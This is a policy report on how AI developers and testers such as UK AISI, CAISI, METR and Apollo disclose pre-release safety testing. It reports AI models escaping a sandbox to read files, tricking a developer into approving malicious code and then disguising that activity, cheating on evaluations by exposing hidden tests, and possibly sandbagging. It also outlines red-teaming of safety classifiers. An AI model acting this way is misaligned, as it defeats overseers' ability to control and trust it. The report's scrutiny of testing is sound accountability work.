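Another objection is that public release is the wrong moment to worry about. If most of the danger comes from companies using powerful models internally, the risk begins before release, so a report on release day is already late and a three-week delay changes little. Paragraph I of the Seoul text partly addresses this because it covers the whole life of a model. Someone could also accept that Google fell short of its commitments but think they were never very important, and so disagree with the letter more about priorities than about facts.

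The two failures made each other worse. The public learned in August that UK AISI had not tested the model before release, too late to affect anyone's decision about adopting it early. If Google had answered the journalists in April, the public would have known when people were just starting to use the model.

Google's disclosures resembled those of other signatories. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. Nolan noted that Meta's model report for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations but had concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The group's reason for choosing Google does not weaken the case against the company.

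### OpenAI's recent reports

A good account of outside testing would include who the testers were, when and for how long they had access to the model, their findings in their own words, and any disagreements with the developer. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to disclose the extent of third-party involvement, which gives them a legal reason to provide some of this information.

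OpenAI names several outside testers. The table of contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists separate sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. It also lists a section on UK AISI's work on monitorability, meaning how easily others can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI published the system card on the day it released the model, so these testers evidently had access before then.

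A section labeled with a tester's name shows who did the work, though the developer may still have written the text. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI says some of its tests of the model's resistance to malicious instructions were run "in collaboration with" the security company Gray Swan, which may leave readers unsure whose conclusions these are.

OpenAI also keeps a dated change log, which lists six revisions in September, including one that corrected values for a health benchmark. Such a log helps readers track what changed between versions. When Google revised its Gemini 2.5 Pro report in April 2025, it added a reference to outside testers, and PauseAI cited archived copies of both versions to document the change.

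OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and published its model report the same day. The contents list of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see whether an outsider's result could have changed the model's official risk level or was included only for information. OpenAI names Sequitur Research as the source of one test, on simulated laboratory work, and calls the test exploratory.

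The same report shows how broad the word "involved" in paragraph VIII can be. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict the outcome of biology experiments, according to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Those academics helped OpenAI assess a risk, but they supplied material for an internal test rather than testing the model themselves.

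The clearest timetable for any of these tests comes from a tester, SecureBio, which works on biological risks. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions, close to the final product, on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days in total, and only a week with the versions closest to launch. The report also says that OpenAI strengthened one version's safeguards after the preliminary findings. If developers published a timetable like this for each of their testers, they would meet most of the parliamentarians' third demand.

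SecureBio published its account on 2 December, 15 days after the release. The British institute, AISI, posted *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, also after the release. A customer deciding on launch day whether to use GPT-6.2 Astra therefore had to rely on what OpenAI had written. The delay may be harmless if the developer's summary is accurate, but the customer cannot yet know whether it is.

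The version of a model that outsiders tested also matters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI examined GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 but could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. Someone who knew only that UK AISI had tested the model before release would have been too reassured.

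### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's model report of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted organisations. Anthropic names METR as one of the outside testers. In the report's summary, it also discloses that during external testing the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic attributes this observation only to "a partner" and rates the incident as low severity.

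Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the incident, but it assigned the severity rating itself, and the partner may have disagreed. Outsiders cannot ask the partner while it remains anonymous. A model report can therefore omit disagreements between testers and developers even when the developer reports every incident truthfully.

A list of testers also doesn't show who was left out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story in which people who spoke to the newspaper said Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the previous model. Paragraph VIII arguably does not oblige a company to announce that a regular tester has missed a release, since it covers only how outsiders are involved. But a regular tester's absence is among the most useful things a company could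 disclose, because readers who know about the earlier tests will probably assume that they continued. Readers of Google's disclosures were in much the same position in the spring of 2025.

Anthropic announced and released the next version on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The outline of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a section of the model report on METR's findings about the model's capabilities. METR probably had the model before release, because the commentary appeared only two days afterward.

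Google DeepMind disclosed less about its outside testers. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the same month as the model, a shorter delay than the one that caused so much trouble in the spring. But the report did not name the testers. According to a complaint posted on Mowshowitz's blog, readers therefore could not verify that the outside institutions were reputable or included any government institute. Named testers, according to the same complaint, could confirm the basic facts on release day and publish their detailed reports later.

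That proposal is sensible and would take Google little effort. Some testers may have good reasons to stay anonymous, particularly if they handle dangerous biological information or work for a government. A company could still say that it was withholding a name and describe the kind of organisation.

Google's case for Gemini 3 Pro is also spread over several documents: a model card, a frontier safety report and a supplement on methods, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of the companies' documents. In April 2025 the company told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report only "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, worried that Google might then release versions tuned for coding or cybersecurity without separate results, although such versions can behave very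 differently from the original. Outside tests have the same problem, because a tester who examined the original model may never have seen the version a customer is using.

The table compares these reports. Google's are at least nine months older than the others, and the company has released newer models since, so its current practice may be better than the table shows.

| Model report | Outside testers named | Access before release | Where readers find the results |
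|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 April 2025 (updated 28 April) | None; Google named four to the press in August | Not for UK AISI; unclear for the others | Google's own text |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None | Unclear | Google's own text |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR; another partner is anonymous | Reportedly not for UK AISI | Anthropic's summary of the partner's finding |
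| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | Yes | Sections under the names of UK AISI and Apollo Research |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Almost certainly | A section on METR's findings |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2, 17 November 2026 | Sequitur Research | Yes, for SecureBio | OpenAI's text; SecureBio and UK AISI published their own results two weeks later |

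### The other signatories

xAI's record on Grok 4 is better than some critics believed, though still poor. The company released the model in July 2025, and TIME wrote on 29 August that it had yet to publish any safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August. Either the magazine overlooked it or xAI posted it later than the date suggests, but in both cases the report came weeks after the model.

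By the following spring, xAI's reporting was more orderly. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers assessments of malicious use and loss of control, as well as tests of dangerous capabilities in the areas its framework covers, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It is unclear how far outsiders took part. In its framework, xAI said only that it "may" show them unredacted documents, so it could have done all the testing itself without breaking any promise made there.

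Meta's reporting appears to have improved since its thin report on Llama 4. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* places the company's report on a newer model, Muse Spark, among those that are much more explicit about external evaluations and how the developer decides on a release. To judge how much this improvement matters, readers would need to know who the testers were and how long they had access.

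Little is clear about outside testing of models from the three Chinese signatories, which also lacked published safety frameworks at the end of 2025.

Even the better reports are slow to compare. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled a table of developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. For one company's cyber tests, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) refers readers to pages 32 to 45 of a model report and then to page 148. The Norwegian research centre Simula also compared Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier reports and with reports by OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, and Simula did not test the models. Signatories could make such comparisons much easier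 by agreeing to present the information that paragraph VIII asks them to provide on a single page, in a common format.

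## Testing by the UK and US government institutes

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration renamed in the autumn of 2026, test frontier models before the public can use them. Their findings deserve to be taken seriously because both institutes are funded by taxpayers rather than developers and employ specialists in attacking AI systems. But neither can require a developer to provide a model. Developers decide whether to sign an agreement, what to hand over and what to do about the results.

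CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### How a government test works

A test starts with a memorandum of understanding between the institute and the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements with the US institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks.

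The developer then hands over the model, often in several versions. Ordinary users get a model that refuses dangerous requests, and if it refuses to help a tester with a pathogen, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have helped. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic gave both institutes versions ranging from an unprotected model to one with full safeguards. The testers could develop an attack on the easiest version and then refine it against the harder ones, as described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

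Testers work faster if they can also see how the defences are built. Anthropic shared its safeguard designs, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from the classifiers that screen messages for harmful content. OpenAI let UK AISI try unreleased prototypes of its defences and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could continue after attempts that would normally have led to a ban.

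Most outside evaluators have far less access than this, but the access makes the results harder to interpret. A criminal who lacked the designs and faced the bans might never find a weakness that UK AISI found. OpenAI makes this point about some of the failures UK AISI found. The point is fair, but developers can also use it to discount awkward findings.

CAISI concentrates on threats to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. UK AISI covers cyber and biological misuse too, but its remit is wider. For GPT-6 Astra, it also tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

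Almost all of this helps to assess a model's risks, the first of the three things paragraph VIII lists. Anthropic says the institutes also advised it on what evidence its risk arguments need and how to monitor a model in use, which comes closer to judging whether its safety measures are adequate. Neither company says it shared internal records that would show whether it follows its framework.

The time allowed for testing varies. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI chose not to tie this work to a single launch. When a test depends on one launch, testers have less chance to recover from a problem, as UK AISI found with the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

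The institute reports its findings privately to the developer, which can fix any faults and send back a new version. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle many times. Anthropic was in daily contact with the UK and US institutes at critical stages.

Publication is the last step, and both the developer and the institute treat it as optional. The developer usually includes a summary of the testing in its model report. The institute may also publish its own account, as UK AISI did for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model came out.

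### The American agreements

The Trump administration kept the two agreements from 2024 but renegotiated them. NIST says they now reflect the commerce secretary's directives to CAISI and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing".

The stated aims also changed. In 2024 NIST planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. In 2026 it wanted the agreements to encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, and it did not mention the British institute. The two institutes were still working together in 2025, when NIST credited their joint work with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and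 Anthropic.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is a lot of work for so small an office, but outsiders can't tell from the total which models CAISI examined or which important ones it missed. Several evaluations may concern the same model, and NIST's description covers tests after release as well as before it.

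Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that the details of the announcement later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The opening paragraphs survive in an email bulletin that NIST sent to subscribers.

### Britain's tests

The British government set up its institute after the Bletchley summit in 2023. The institute says it had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025. It also agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, access and staff, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

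The best-documented results of that pact are from late 2024, when the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each shortly before its release. They compared each model with earlier ones on tasks in biology, hacking and software development. Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking exercises, slightly below the 35% solved by the best model it was compared with, and o1 later solved 45%. The American testers also attacked Claude's built-in safeguards with publicly known methods and succeeded in most cases.

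Later models have scored much higher, but the reports are still a useful example of what governments can publish. The institutes described their methods, gave numerical results and reported that a developer's safeguards had failed, all under their own names. The Claude report came out about four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report about two weeks after.

UK AISI has continued to publish findings that are unfavorable to AI companies. In early August 2026 it reported that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet during supposedly controlled tests of their hacking ability. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to trick a human developer into approving malicious code for a real software project, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when the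 developer became suspicious. These findings reached journalists without passing through either company's model report. Publishing them was risky for the institute, which needs the companies' goodwill to test their next models.

The institute's access also depended on the US government. At some point the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share unreleased models with UK AISI. It had reversed the request by 11 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report. If the request was already in force in early September, it would explain why Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but not why OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, published two days after Anthropic's, included UK AISI's tests. Perhaps OpenAI had shared the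 model before the request, or took the request less seriously.

In either case, the British government had no legal right to insist on testing. The companies whose models it most wants to test are American, and a request from the US government may have been enough to interrupt an arrangement that took years to build.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The best evidence that government tests change products comes from the posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

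| Who tested | What they tested | What they found | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user | Two flaws that could let a skilled attacker take over a session | Fixed them within one business day |
| UK AISI | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities | Fixed engineering and enforcement faults and retrained some filters |
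| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's classifiers | Hidden instructions that misled the filters | Patched the weakness |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's classifiers | A general method of evading detection | Redesigned the structure of its safeguards |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's classifiers | An automated system for improving attacks, which produced a new way through | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

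CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how much a persistent tester can add. The team at first thought the flaws it had found were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. A tester with a checklist and a deadline might well have stopped there. The team went on to bypass those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time.

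CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its team understand the system, but the team red-teamed the product after release, so customers were already using it with the flaws the team found. OpenAI fixed them impressively quickly. The case is also a good argument for continuing to test after release, as the 2024 agreement allowed.

Anthropic's redesign is probably the most significant of the five responses because it targeted the whole class of attacks. Patching a single attack would have left similar ones open, though Anthropic could still have truthfully reported the problem as fixed.

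OpenAI also reports UK AISI's opinion that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack. They also triggered many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. This is better evidence than a count of repairs because it concerns how hard the whole system was to break afterwards.

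Both accounts come from the companies, which had every reason to choose flattering examples. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each endorsed the accounts by publishing a note that referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Serious errors in the posts are therefore unlikely, but the endorsements don't show how typical these cases are. OpenAI says it sorted UK AISI's reports by urgency and describes the fixes that "some" of them led to, but it doesn't say what happened to the rest.

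Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes postponing a launch because of a finding. Government testing still affected what they released, since UK AISI's work led OpenAI to change its safeguards before GPT-5 came out, and Anthropic made some of its repairs before deployment.

### The case for quiet, voluntary cooperation

The UK AI Security Institute says this work is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Private feedback suits both purposes because a government can learn what a model can do without telling the public, and a developer can fix a weakness before others learn of it.

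Early publication could also help attackers and reveal companies' commercial secrets. Companies would be unlikely to show their unreleased defences to testers who might soon describe them in public.

Voluntary cooperation may also get testers better access than a legal order would. A law could require a company to provide a model, but it would be harder to write one that made engineers hold weekly meetings, build special test versions and explain where they thought the defences were weak. Anthropic says that deeper access let government testers find subtler problems, and OpenAI says much the same. NIST says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid changes in AI. For an office with a budget of $10 million a year, there is also a serious argument for voluntary cooperation because the companies do much of the work of making their systems testable.

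The argument for secrecy is much stronger before a developer fixes a fault than after. The companies' own posts describe weaknesses, attacks and fixes in some detail, so developers can evidently publish a lot safely once a fault is gone. For every test, an institute could also publish which model it tested, for how long, whether it found anything serious and whether the developer dealt with it, without helping an attacker.

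The argument for voluntary access depends on companies continuing to want the tests, as some clearly do for now. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. The proposal is part of its plan for a single national safety regime, which would also suit OpenAI because it currently faces different laws in different states. A developer could become less enthusiastic if the tests started to delay its products.

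### American testing since June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order requires neither a licence nor approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

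The order limits the tests to cybersecurity and has agencies other than CAISI lead them. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The new tests may build on CAISI's existing ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

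The Brennan Center doubts that the new agencies have staff to spare for this division of labour, which would otherwise be sensible. The cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks broader expertise in AI.

CAISI also stopped publishing its research. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued largely on commercial grounds, pointing out that CAISI's public research had exposed security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and that open findings help American researchers and companies. ABC News reported the halt in publication more than four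 months after the letter.

Budd's letter also points out that the June order lets the director of the NSA decide when it is appropriate to share the new assessments with developers and researchers. A developer cannot fix what the testers found if the agency withholds the assessment. The repairs of 2025 all depended on prompt, detailed feedback, so this discretion could harm safety more than the loss of public reports. Withholding may make sense in some cases, such as when a finding would reveal how the NSA itself breaks into computers.

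The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House then briefed companies privately. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer could therefore say that it had taken part in government testing under this framework, and the public could not find out what the testing involved.

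One CAISI director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

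By then the centre had also changed its name. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but because CAISI no longer publishes, outsiders would find it very hard to notice an altered finding.

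### Power over a release

A developer can release a model even if a government tester disagrees that it is safe. The June order limits the government's time to 30 days and does not prevent the company from releasing the model after that. The Brennan Center notes that the order does not specify what happens if the tests are unfinished or the two sides still disagree on a fix.

Other parts of the American government can restrict a model. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was much harsher than anything in the testing agreements. The bureau apparently acted because another company, a competitor or partner, had warned it that foreign adversaries might get round the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. The directive does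 not seem to have resulted from a government test, and the classified testing process did not yet exist.

Testing is voluntary, but developers may feel less free to ignore testers than that suggests. In February 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. After seeing this, a developer might delay a release to avoid a dispute with the government, even with no legal duty to do so.

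That sort of pressure is a poor substitute for a rule. It can work on a company that has fallen out with the administration but fail on one with allies there, regardless of what the testers find. It could also make developers less candid. When a company gives CAISI a model without safeguards, people from other agencies may examine it too, and the company might reasonably worry that another agency will use the results against it.

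Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the government's early access to models but asked Congress to make it mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration has moved slightly toward mandatory rules. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. This requirement gives testers no new right to examine a model before release.

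### Signatories outside the agreements

The American agreements announced in 2024 and 2026 cover five of the twenty Seoul signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. These five include the developers of the strongest public models, so the coverage is better than it would appear from the count alone. But the agreements don't cover six other American signatories, including Meta and Amazon, or any of the nine from other countries.

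Another gap in the new American framework is that it applies only to developers of closed models, whose inner workings stay secret, and exempts anyone who releases an open model for others to download, according to Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal story. The administration apparently expects outside developers to find and correct the flaws as an open model spreads. They may well find some, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

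An institute can test an open model without permission once the model is available to download. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models and published its criticisms of them. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, yet CAISI published more about the security of its models than about most of the American models it tested under agreements.

The pledge to consider tests by "home governments" refers to national authorities in China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and France for the signatories based there. Mistral also comes under the European Union's AI Office, which has legal powers that the UK and US institutes lack. UK AISI could offer to test any of these companies' unreleased models, but each company would be free to refuse.

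## Testing by hired and partner organisations

Private companies and non-profits also test frontier models before release, at the developer's invitation. They have no official standing and, like the government institutes, they see only what the developer chooses to show them. Some also need the developer's permission before they can publish.

### The testers and their money

METR began as a project at the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, so it mostly tests whether a model can carry out long software and research tasks on its own.

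METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept free model access from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Donors fund METR. Its *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, and earlier support from the Audacious Project, which raises money for large charitable projects.

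An unpaid tester has no fee to lose if it publishes a harsh conclusion, but it could still lose access to the next model. Social ties are also a concern in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

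The comparison with accountants is fair, and METR would probably fail the accountants' test. A replacement would also be hard to staff, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them know each other. These social ties need not make a tester lenient, since many people in these circles are very worried about AI, but readers cannot measure whether the ties make testing more lenient or stricter.

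Apollo Research, founded in 2023, specialises in models that deceive people. For the Bletchley summit that year, it built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its user (Apollo Research, 2024). Much of its later work concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Apollo is partly a research partner of the companies it assesses. With OpenAI, it has stress-tested training methods meant to prevent scheming and studied how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a new arrangement with OpenAI. In it, Apollo treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential protection. Such explanations let readers judge how much a finding is worth, even if Apollo has to leave out some of the evidence.

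Other testers, including SecureBio, Sequitur Research and Gray Swan, cover narrower subjects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as testers of that model.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors who work inside developers. Its conditions on independence would suit any tester. Frontier developers should not own or govern the testing organisation or give it other significant business, and no payment should depend on what it finds. These conditions allow an ordinary fee, which seems right because banning all payment would leave the work to organisations funded by donors.

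### The terms of a test

METR can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. It lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, and 12 of them came from partnerships with developers. The other three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

Before testing, the developer and the tester sign an agreement that covers confidentiality. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. Anthropic has an unpaid agreement with METR to assess how far a model could automate AI research. Under that agreement, METR drafts a summary, Anthropic may review and edit it, and METR approves the final version.

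The agreed text then appears both in Anthropic's model report and on METR's website, so a reader who checks METR's site for a second opinion will find the same wording, which Anthropic had a chance to edit.

METR also has its own confidentiality rules, which it described in a February 2026 post. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff may use only public information when commenting on developers. METR warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, because this helps others work out by elimination what they do have access to. These rules would make it hard for a journalist to learn from staff that a developer had stopped inviting METR.

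Testers also have secrets to protect from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of private test questions. A developer that obtained the questions could train a model on them, and the model's next score would mean little. Yet testers usually have to send their questions through the developer's servers to get answers.

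The most basic access is through an API, which lets the tester's software send prompts to the model. A developer may also provide a version with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model cheated or recognised a test. The developer may also answer questions about training. Those answers help testers judge how far to trust the written reasoning, because it is unreliable if the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent.

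### GPT-5: a checklist of assurances

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. One of its main measures is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's figure for GPT-5 was 137 minutes, or 161 excluding spurious failures, as a commenter noted in *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread.

A low score is reassuring only if the model did not underperform on purpose. METR therefore had another AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR determine that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also revealed many cases of cheating.

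METR then asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that the capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by rapidly automating AI research, replicating itself beyond human control, or sabotaging its developer's work.

The checklist let METR draw conclusions that it could not have reached by prompting the model. But METR had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust, and the public could not read all of them. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote in a forum comment that METR had redacted some details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August.

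Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR usefully listed them, so readers could at least see what kind of evidence was missing. The missing details about the checklist matter most, because they would show exactly what OpenAI had promised.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers to one question

By June 2026 METR was getting much more access and information from OpenAI. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR (2026) lists access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding software for outside assessors, updated answers to a questionnaire, other benchmark scores and information about incidents inside the company. METR does not say how long the access lasted.

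The main measurement, the time horizon, failed because its value depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests.

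| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

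That conclusion is plausible, but much of the evidence came from OpenAI. The finding also does not confirm OpenAI's own rating. The company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the model does not reach "High" in self-improvement, the level below Critical. A model could be well past High and still fit METR's finding.

The model cheated and concealed misconduct in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring caught relevant incidents, which the company reported to METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If later models appeared to behave much better, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

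A fall in a model's detected misconduct could mean that training has removed its bad tendencies, or only that it has become better at hiding them. METR says that traditional pre-release tests can't show which has happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But its contract gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on.

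### Claude Opus 5.5: ten business days

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and METR (2026) published its summary the same day. METR had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. One was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested how well Opus 5.5 could reason about conceptual arguments.

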